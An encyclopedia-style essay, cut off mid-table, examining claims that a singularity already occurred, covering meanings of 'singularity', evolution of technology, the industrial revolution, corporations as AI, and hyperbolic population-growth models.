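# Claims that a singularity has already happened, and the idea that technology is a stage of evolution

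## What do "singularity" and "evolution" mean in these claims?

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity has already happened, that it is known as the industrial revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

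In writing about technology, a singularity is, roughly, a break in history so deep that life afterwards differs in kind from life before. Most authors who use the word place the break in the future. A smaller group thinks it has already happened, and dates it to the industrial revolution, to a bend in long-run growth figures, or to the AI systems built since 2025. The related idea that technology evolves is older. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and people have argued ever since over whether technology evolves as living things do and whether it might be the next stage of life. "Singularity" and "evolution" each have several meanings, and whether a claim is true often depends on which meaning the author picks, so people who disagree may both be right.

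### Four meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that authors mix them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Claims that a singularity has already happened mostly use four meanings.

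| Sense | What "singularity" means |
|---|---|
| Growth sense | A date at which a growth curve, if continued, would reach infinity |
| Prediction sense | A point beyond which people living before it cannot foresee what happens |
| Intelligence sense | The arrival of machines that far surpass people and design still better machines |
| Transformation sense | Any rapid, irreversible change that remakes human life |

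Accounts of the term usually start with *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Some later authors quote this as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he does not record who used which phrase. The passage comes just after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Whether von Neumann meant that is unknown. Ulam says he liked to make ironical comments on history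 in mathematical language, so the phrase may have been partly a joke. Taken at face value, the acceleration suggests the growth sense of "singularity", and the end of human affairs as we know them suggests the transformation sense.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought superhuman machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The loop, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems with little human help, is now called recursive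 self-improvement. Good also thought it would start soon after machines matched people. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. The earliest citation under *Singularity* in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* is a column he wrote for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared that moment to the centre of a black hole and said the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

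Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explained that the image comes from the collapse of stars. When a heavy enough star collapses, its gravity becomes so strong that light cannot escape. The boundary of this region is the event horizon, and nothing inside it can return. At the centre is the singularity itself, where, in the words of Stephen Hawking that Brand quotes, "our ability to predict the future would break down". The image therefore includes both a point of no return and a failure of prediction, and it is easy to confuse the two. The prediction sense of "singularity" uses only the second, which is relative to a person. Perhaps no one alive in 1700 could have come close to foreseeing the world of 1950, but it was familiar to the people who lived in it.

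Vinge gave the fullest version of his view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), ten years after the *Omni* column. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is the prediction sense. But he also named a cause, the creation of minds greater than human, and said that for him this was the essence of the singularity. He allowed for more ways of reaching it than Good did. Computers might wake up, or large networks together with their users; links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's remark because he took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary technical progress. By Vinge's standard, the spread of steam engines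 and railways would count as a singularity only if it had produced a mind greater than human, however much else it changed.

The loosest meaning comes from *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Without the word "future", the definition fits the industrial revolution fairly well. It might also fit the beginning of farming, if a few thousand years count as fast. The definition sets no threshold of speed or depth, so two people can agree on every fact about the nineteenth century and still disagree about whether it contained a singularity in this sense. Kurzweil's forecast goes much further than his definition. He expected people to merge with their machines, and the non-biological part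 of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain before 2100.

Something can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Sandberg describes a toy model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. Y eventually passes X, so machines overtake people without any acceleration or any curve approaching infinity. For centuries, a population could also follow a curve that heads toward infinity without anyone building a thinking machine. ABC News explained Altman's "singularity" as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which suggests the intelligence sense, but the remarks it quotes from him include no definition.

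### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth sense needs some arithmetic. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so that the doubling time stays the same. At about 1.4 percent a year, a quantity doubles every 50 years:

| Year | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

However long exponential growth continues, the size on any given date is finite. Such growth can still surprise people. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of his lake and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, seven doublings multiply them by 128, and he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. The change looks sudden to him, although the percentage growth rate stayed the same. Kurzweil calls the point where such growth becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". The knee is a poor way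 to date a singularity because it moves when the graph is redrawn on a different scale.

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that the first doubling again takes 50 years, but that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Year | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 96.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
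| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Years since the last doubling | – | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

The waiting times 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … add up to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 100. The table follows the formula size = 100 / (100 − t), where t is the year. Year 100 is a singularity in the growth sense.

A single equation covers both cases. Let X be the stock of knowledge (or people, or output) and let it grow as

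X′(t) = gX(t)^φ

where X′ is the increase per year, g is a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly the existing stock speeds up the making of more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity in finite time. Below 1, the percentage rate falls as X grows. The hyperbolic table has φ = 2 and g = 0.01, which means that the quantity grows at 1 percent a year when its size is 1, at 2 percent when its size is 2, and so on.

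Sandberg describes a well-known explanation for this kind of growth, by the economist Michael Kremer. In Kremer's model, output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology increases the population without making anyone richer. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas. Together, these assumptions imply that the population L obeys L′(t) = cL(t)², where c is a constant. This is the equation above with φ = 2.

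Sandberg remarks that few authors, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and he quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom mathematical singularities of this kind "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the equation may describe population growth well for a long time and then fail near the critical date, when something it leaves out (food, space, people choosing to have fewer children) begins to matter. A past singularity in the growth sense therefore implies that growth left the fitted curve, usually by slowing down, before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

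Kurzweil's singularity is not one in the growth sense, because he says that the growth rates he forecasts remain finite. He introduces the word with the function y = 1/x, which rises towards infinity as x approaches zero. But his own curves are exponential or "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and both are finite on every date.

### What "evolution" requires

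In everyday speech, "evolution" can mean any development over a long time, such as that of stars, languages, or car designs. Kurzweil uses the word in nearly this way. He defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order" and counts physics and chemistry as its first epoch, even though atoms don't reproduce or inherit anything. If evolution requires only this, technology clearly evolves.

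The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave a stricter test in 1970. He argued that natural selection takes place in any population that meets three conditions: its members vary, offspring resemble their parents in the features that vary (inheritance), and the number of offspring a member leaves depends at least partly on those features.

Finches on the small Galápagos island of Daphne Major show all three. The birds differ in the depth of their beaks, and chicks take after their parents. In 1977 a drought left few small, soft seeds. Birds with deep beaks could crack the large, hard seeds that remained, so more of them lived to breed, and the next generation had deeper beaks on average. If beak depth had depended only on what a chick ate in the nest, the same birds would have died, but the next generation's beaks would have been no deeper on average than before.

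Lewontin's conditions do not require genes, or even life, so one can sensibly ask whether hammers or computer programs meet them. They do not require progress either. When heavy rain brought the small seeds back to Daphne Major a few years later, selection favoured smaller beaks again. Showing that technology meets the conditions therefore does not show that it is heading in any particular direction, let alone towards Kurzweil's increasing order.

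Four further terms from evolutionary biology recur in arguments about machines.

A Darwinian population is a group of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that natural selection can act on them. The finches of Daphne Major are an example. The stars in a galaxy are not a Darwinian population because, although they vary a great deal, they do not reproduce and so cannot pass on differences such as brightness.

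A replicator is anything that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. Genes are the standard example. Another is a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. The letter depends entirely on its readers to copy it, just as most tools depend on people.

An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole, such as a cell or an animal. A finch's wing doesn't qualify because wings don't produce offspring of their own. Some cases are harder to classify, such as honeybees. Most workers in a colony never breed, and biologists disagree about whether to count the bee, the colony or both as individuals.

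A major evolutionary transition is a change in how living things store and pass on inherited information, or in which units reproduce as wholes. For example, cells that had lived and divided alone became parts of many-celled bodies, which then reproduced as wholes. Sandberg notes that in such transitions the smaller parts merge without becoming alike and often end up dependent on the larger whole.

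### How the two claims connect

Kurzweil holds a version of both ideas. He divides history into six epochs, each of which builds on the information-processing methods of the one before: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. His singularity begins with the fifth epoch. By the same reasoning, if technology continues evolution, a past singularity may be one threshold in a longer series, with comparable ones before it and perhaps more to come.

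However, either claim can be true without the other. Factories and railways could have permanently transformed human life by 1918 even if no machine has ever belonged to a Darwinian population. Tools could also have varied, spread by copying and undergone selection since the Stone Age, but so slowly that no century stands out as a break. Even a major evolutionary transition can be slow, and people living through one that took ten thousand generations would not notice it.

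## Was the industrial revolution the singularity?

Shalizi posted *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* on his blog on 28 November 2010 and introduced it as a "semi-crank pet notion". In a few paragraphs, he lists things that people expect of a future singularity, writes "Check" after each, and gives almost no historical evidence. The history supports some of the items much better than others.

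### The checklist

Shalizi begins with "exponential yet basically unpredictable growth of technology", which makes long-range forecasting impossible, even for geniuses. Some technologies did grow exponentially for a while. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and about 100,000 in 1833, a doubling roughly every five years. Forecasting was hard even for William Stanley Jevons, one of the best economists of the century. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he calculated that if Britain's use of coal kept growing at 3.5 percent a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961. He wanted to show that such growth could not last, and he thought petroleum too scarce to replace coal. British coal output peaked below 300 million tons in 1913, yet the country was far richer in 1961 than Jevons had thought possible without cheap coal. Shalizi's first item therefore holds,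 although looms and coal were among the fastest-growing parts of an economy that grew much more slowly as a whole.

The transformation of human life, including "our ecology, mentality and social organization", is the easiest item to defend. About a third of the people of England and Wales lived in towns in 1801, just over half in 1851 and nearly four fifths in 1911. Higher material living standards did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours, according to an LSE article on early industrial England (2022), but a transformation doesn't have to be an improvement. A more serious limit on the claim is geographical, since most of the world's people lived in the countryside until about 2007.

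Shalizi borrows the phrase "the annihilation of space and time", which people were already using when the first railways opened. In 1754 a coach company advertised a ten-day summer journey between London and Edinburgh. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first steam line between two cities, opened in 1830. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, and in 1862 an express train ran from London to Edinburgh in ten and a half hours. The telegraph brought an even greater increase in speed. News of Abraham Lincoln's murder in April 1865 took twelve days to reach London by ship. From July 1866 a cable under the Atlantic could carry such news in minutes, although the minimum charge was at first £20, several months' wages for a labourer.

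Railways also changed how clocks were set. Bristol's local time was ten minutes behind London's, but the railway between the two cities ran on London time from 1840. On 18 November 1883, the railways of the United States and Canada replaced about fifty time standards with a few time zones. "Annihilation" is a fair word for what happened to messages, but an exaggeration for people and freight. Travel between Edinburgh and London became about twenty times faster, but crossing the Atlantic still took most of a week in 1914.

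The "fusion of humanity and machines" is the weakest item. The best case for it is the factory, where machines set the pace of work. Even the reforming Factory Act of 1833 let British mill owners work thirteen-year-olds for twelve hours a day. In 1913 Henry Ford's engineers introduced a moving assembly line at his plant in Highland Park, Michigan. Within months it cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half, largely by bringing the work to men who stood still and repeated one task. Kurzweil's merger would put machines inside people's bodies and brains. The assembly line did not do that, even if one could call a man who worked on it part of the machine. The nearest things to such a merger before 1918 were probably spectacles and artificial limbs, which are much older than factories.

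Shalizi next points to "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", by which he means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy. *AI as social technology* (2026), which he wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell, gives an example from the historian William Cronon. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The grades left out most of what a farmer knew about his crop. Owners of the grain elevators, where the city stored its grain, exploited this by mixing just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to earn a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Bureaucracies processed information on a similar scale. For the 1890 census, American clerks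 punched cards for some 63 million people, and electrical machines counted the cards.

Shalizi's final item is that these networks have an "implacable drive" to expand. They did expand. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths in 1914. It is harder to tell whether the drive belonged to the networks or to the shareholders, ministers and generals inside them. Shalizi settles for "drive" because "purpose" sounds too human to him, and he grants that the networks "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

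### One lifetime, or two stages

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson also thinks the singularity is behind us. In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, he offers his mother's life as evidence. She was born in a small town on the Green River in Kentucky. The nearest city was thirty miles away, an overnight trip by steamboat that the family took once a year, when they sold the tobacco crop. She knew the tenor Enrico Caruso only as a name in the newspaper until a record of his voice arrived by boat. Later she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding, and two weeks before she died, her daughter telephoned from Thailand. Bisson argues that she died in a different world from the one she was born into, and that this won't happen to his own generation.

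A lifetime is a useful measure because it sets a minimum speed, which the transformation sense of "singularity" lacks. The change has to be fast enough for one person to remember life before and after it. But the date depends on whose lifetime is used. Someone born in Manchester in 1780 would put the break before 1850, while someone born in a Chinese village in 1950 might put it after 1980.

Bisson sees the whole process as an S-shaped curve that started with printing and the European discovery of the Americas five hundred years ago, rose steeply around 1900, and is now flattening out. He thinks everything since the steep rise has been refinement, as the iPod was of the Victrola, a wind-up record player. He extends this to computers, which he says "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". This was already false by 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one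 of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's programmers played far worse than it did and could not have told it which moves to make.

Three years after Shalizi's original post, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) took up the claim in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* and divided the break into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, was the British industrial revolution, which opened up the possibilities. The second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns into which the rest of the world is likely to grow.

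He argues for starting in 1750 because historians of later periods can no longer leave out economic change. Before 1800, he says, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so a historian of any one century could treat it as fixed. Its changes became visible only over some 500 years. Since 1800, changes in how people make and use things have driven the history of single centuries. Most people in rich cities now teach, nurse, entertain or administer other people instead of growing food, making cloth or putting up buildings, and the remaining farmers and factory workers mostly control machines.

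DeLong does not think the change is complete. In 2013, by his figures, only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and he expected the rest to spend much of the next two centuries catching up. His singularity is therefore very uneven, having reached a software engineer in Seoul but not a subsistence farmer in Chad.

### Are markets and corporations already artificial intelligences?

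Shalizi and Farrell expanded Shalizi's remark about information-processing into a larger claim in a June 2023 essay in *The Economist*. The essay discusses a popular internet picture that shows a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as a shoggoth. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft that served their makers and then rebelled. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes the essay's central passage, which says that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. Farrell and Shalizi write that the "true Singularity began at least two centuries ago", with the industrial revolution.

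Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explained that the monsters work by summarizing knowledge. A large economy depends on far more knowledge than any one brain can hold. Prices let people use that knowledge without having it. A maker of car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how anyone mines it. Officials sort people and land into categories that they can count and tax. Opinion polls reduce millions of half-formed views to a few percentages. Each summary is lossy, meaning that it discards detail nobody can recover from it. Someone who loses a job to a price change or falls into the wrong official category experiences the system as huge and indifferent, even though it consists of other people.

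The science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) went further, telling a hackers' congress in Leipzig that people had invented artificial intelligence between 1553 and 1844. He meant corporations, which he called "very old, very slow AIs". In 1553 London merchants pooled their money for the voyage that led to the Muscovy Company, an early joint-stock company. In 1844 a British law let people pay a fee to register a company as a legal person.

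Stross argues that corporations have goals and act on them, and that they can replace all their human members, as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its other purposes, a corporation must bring in revenue to survive. He compares this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. However, Stross dismisses the singularity as Christianity in disguise. Quiet Babylon's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had already linked corporations to the singularity.

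Stross's claim is nearly the opposite of Farrell and Shalizi's, though the two are easily confused. Stross thinks that corporations resemble AI because both pursue goals, whereas Farrell thinks that language models resemble markets because neither pursues anything, and he writes that "none are actually intelligent". Farrell developed this view with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model has summarised. Companies now sell such models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so it is harder to distinguish a summary from an agent than it was in early 2025.

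Farrell wrote in 2023 that once you understand the older monsters "you stop worrying about the Singularity", but this doesn't follow. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had explained why in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It was a reply to the writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears of AI were really fears of capitalism. Alexander agreed that companies and a future AI might both chase a goal at the expense of everything else people value. But he pointed out that stars resemble fusion power plants too, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. By 2025 Farrell and his co-authors were more careful and allowed that artificial agents with human abilities might one day exist.

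### Which sense of "singularity" fits?

If anything counts as a singularity in the transformation sense, the industrial revolution does. The only doubtful part of that definition is "irreversible". Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, suggest that the nineteenth century may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of wealth and power. China's rise since 1980 fits this view quite well. But China rose by industrialising, so the change in how people live could be permanent even if Europe's lead was temporary.

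Whether the industrial revolution fits the prediction sense depends on how strictly one reads it. If it only requires that people before the break could not foresee life after it, the industrial revolution qualifies, since nobody in 1750 foresaw 1918, but so do many other events. In 1500, an inhabitant of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, could not have foreseen what the Spanish would do to the city in 1521. Since about 1800, nearly every generation has failed to foresee the world of its great-grandchildren. This looks more like a permanent condition than a single point, and it started at about the time Shalizi says it did.

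The industrial revolution falls well short of a singularity by Vinge's standard, which requires a change that people from before it could not understand even with an explanation. He liked to say that Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two. Twain could not have predicted a mobile phone, but someone could explain one to him. In Vinge's view, no one could explain to us what minds much greater than ours were doing. His slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), list printing, farming and fire as possible comparisons for the singularity, then suggest that the closest is probably "the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom".

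The industrial revolution also fails to qualify in the intelligence sense, at least if the machines are steam engines. A defender of Shalizi has to count markets, states and corporations as the machines, which is more plausible than it may sound. Boeing, for example, can design an airliner, which no single person could do. Vinge's routes to the singularity included networks together with their users, and in his 2005 slides he describes humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) also offers something like the second half of the definition. He calls the rise of modern states and corporations the "First Singularity" and observes that these artificial agents are now building AI, which might bring about a second.

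I. J. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, though, and groups excel at only some of them, doing best where they can divide up the work. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries in a single game over the internet. His opponents chose their moves by voting and had strong young players to advise them. Lawyers, managers and members of parliament redesigned nineteenth-century companies at human speed; the companies did not make themselves cleverer with little human help. Shalizi himself wrote in Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023) that markets and states "actually run on human beings". A reader of Language Log concluded that such institutions would vanish if humanity did, whereas people who fear AI are thinking of something that could carry on without us.

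The defender's best reply is probably to give up the intelligence sense of "singularity" and ask why it should matter so much. Perell does this openly in *The Singularity is Here*, where he takes a dictionary definition of the singularity, removes artificial intelligence from it, and finds that what remains happened long ago. Using the word this way is legitimate, but it makes the claim much less surprising and raises the question of what else would count as a singularity.

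Farming is the obvious candidate for an earlier singularity. It transformed ecology, diet and social organisation, and it spread relentlessly without anyone planning it. It may also have made life worse, according to a guess on the blog Cold Takes. In Uruk, in what is now Iraq, officials were using the earliest known writing to keep track of barley and beer before 3000 BC, so a bureaucracy was already processing information. Within a century of the 1450s, printing had changed what Europeans could know and believe. None of the three meets all of Shalizi's criteria, because none collapsed distance as the telegraph did. But the factory hardly passes the test of fusion either, so applying the criteria strictly would rule out the industrial revolution too. Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues blur the boundary further by grouping writing and print with markets and bureaucracies.

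Two tests exclude most of the older cases. DeLong's test is that the change must remake the economy within a century or so. Farming took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, and printing left most people working the land much as before. Runciman excludes ancient Rome on the grounds that modern states and corporations follow a blueprint that works almost anywhere, in Denmark as well as in South Korea, while earlier institutions were hard to transplant. This difference seems to be a matter of degree, since several towns in Roman Spain received charters in nearly identical words late in the first century. DeLong's test is better because it is about speed, which is why people began using the word "singularity".

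### Why 1918?

Shalizi gives no reason for ending in 1918. He may have adopted the boundary of what historians often call the "long nineteenth century", which ran from the French Revolution to the First World War. The date could also be defended by what existed by then. Engineers had built aeroplanes, assembly lines, radio transmitters and a factory that made fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and the war had taught governments to direct whole economies. Anything built later could be counted as a refinement, since Bisson holds that later machines are refinements of earlier ones. But the same reasoning would support a much earlier date, because one could equally call the railway a refinement of Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which was pumping water out of a mine in 1712.

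The case against 1918 is strong. Antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and computers all came later, and world population has since grown from under 2 billion to over 8 billion. About two thirds of DeLong's second stage falls after 1918. So does nearly everything in Bisson's story that could not have happened to his grandmother: Franklin Roosevelt on the radio, television from New York, and the flight to the wedding.

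The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, agreed with Shalizi's post almost word for word and added that innovation over the past half-century had been slower than in any such period since the end of the eighteenth century. That would support an end somewhere, though more naturally around 1960 than in 1918. One of his readers objected that much of the world, China above all, was still industrialising. Other writers choose different dates again:

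| Writer | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Bisson | About 500 years ago, with printing | Flattening out now |
| Perell | End of the sixteenth century, in Western Europe | Possibly slowing since the 1970s |
| Runciman | Seventeenth century, with the modern state | States and corporations still dominate |
| DeLong | About 1750 | About 2010, but incomplete in most countries |
| *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* | The industrial revolution | 1918 |
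| *AI as social technology* | Two centuries ago | Still under way |

The table lists Shalizi twice. In 2010 he wrote that the singularity was over. By 2026 he and Farrell were describing AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". On this later view, the singularity has been going on for about two hundred years and did not end in 1918.

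## Do growth figures show a singularity behind us?

People who date the singularity by changes in daily life disagree by centuries. Growth figures seem to give a firmer answer, because a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a specific date. The best-known of these dates was Friday, 13 November 2026, when world population was predicted to become infinite. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day.

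### The doomsday equation

The date comes from a short article in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, asked how growth per head depends on the size of a population. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and growth per head means births minus deaths in a year, divided by the number of people. Among fruit flies in a milk bottle, growth per head falls as the bottle fills, because the flies compete for food, and their number levels off. People might do the opposite, the article suggested, because they can communicate. Larger populations can form larger coalitions against hunger and disease, so growth per head could rise with numbers:

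N′(t) / N(t) = aN^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are positive constants. Multiplying both sides by N gives the increase per year:

N′(t) = aN^(1 + 1/k)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with φ = 1 + 1/k. The case k = 1 shows most simply why it leads to infinity. The yearly increase is then aN², which means that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A positive number that keeps falling by a fixed amount reaches zero on a definite date, t0, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. For other values of k, the quantity that falls steadily is N^(−1/k), and the solution is

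N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a and k.

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. They found t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, anyone can use the formula without a calculator: divide 179 billion by the number of years left. The exact formula gives these values:

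| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 68.87 | 2.7 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | 0 | Infinite | 8.3 billion |

In the formula, N doubles when (t0 − t)^k halves, which means the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), or 2.014 when k = 0.99. Each doubling therefore takes 1 − 1/2.014, or about half, of the time left. This gives a doubling time of 35 years in 1958 and 13 or 14 years in 2000. By May 2025, it would have been nine months, the length of one pregnancy, for a population of roughly 120 billion.

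The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had a margin of five and a half years on either side, so naming the day was a joke. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe the population would become infinite either, and wanted birth control. The article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a UN-based projection of 8.301 billion people for 1 July, growing at 0.83 percent a year, which comes to about 8.33 billion by 13 November.

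### When did the population leave the curve?

Several letters to *Science* attacked the article, and one called it "manifestly absurd". But its prediction held up fairly well for the next three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall recently wrote in *Science* that the curve was more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

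Writers disagree about when the success ended. Scott Alexander puts the break at about 1960, just as the article appeared. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it at around 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. Separating the growth rate from the total population resolves most of this disagreement. The curve's growth rate is k/(t0 − t), which rises from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 1.9 percent in 1975 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, dropped below the curve's in about 1975, and was under 1.5 percent by 2000. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the total well ahead of the curve, and the curve took about twenty years to catch up.

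The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster got the picture right "just as that picture ceased to be right". In the same article, the demographer Dean Spears is more critical and thinks there was never any reason to expect ever-faster growth. Most of the boom came from saving children who would once have died, through sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. If Spears is right, the curve matched the data well after 1960 partly by luck, because medicine reached the poor countries quickly at about the right time, and the equation included hardly any sign that this could happen only once.

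### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster's coalitions were a vague explanation for the curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a better one, the loop behind L′ = cL², in which more people have more ideas, and those ideas produce extra food, which supports more people. The first link works because ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once. A big population therefore gets more out of each idea, as well as having more ideas.

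The model implies that the growth rate should be roughly proportional to the population. The figures that DeLong (1998) takes from Kremer allow a rough check:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
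| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
| 1950 to 1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

The pattern holds fairly well from the year 1000 onwards, except in the half-century that included both world wars. It fits the first thousand years AD badly. That period began with more than three times as many people as there were in 1000 BC, yet growth was only about a third as fast.

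Kremer also used something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology and the densest population. On Kremer's figures, by 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas fewer than one, and Australia about one for every forty square kilometres. Tasmanians had simpler tools than the Australians across the strait. Many historians now put the American population several times higher than Kremer did, but this doesn't change the order. The regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate, so a handful of cases can't prove much. Still, they fit the prediction, and they don't depend on the shape of a growth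 curve.

### A cancelled singularity

If the loop drove the acceleration, breaking either link should have ended it. Alexander argued in 2019 that this is what happened, and that the singularity was "cancelled" around 1960. He drew on an observation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who lists in *Hyperbolic growth* how long world output took to double each time, using estimates that DeLong had put together:

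| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
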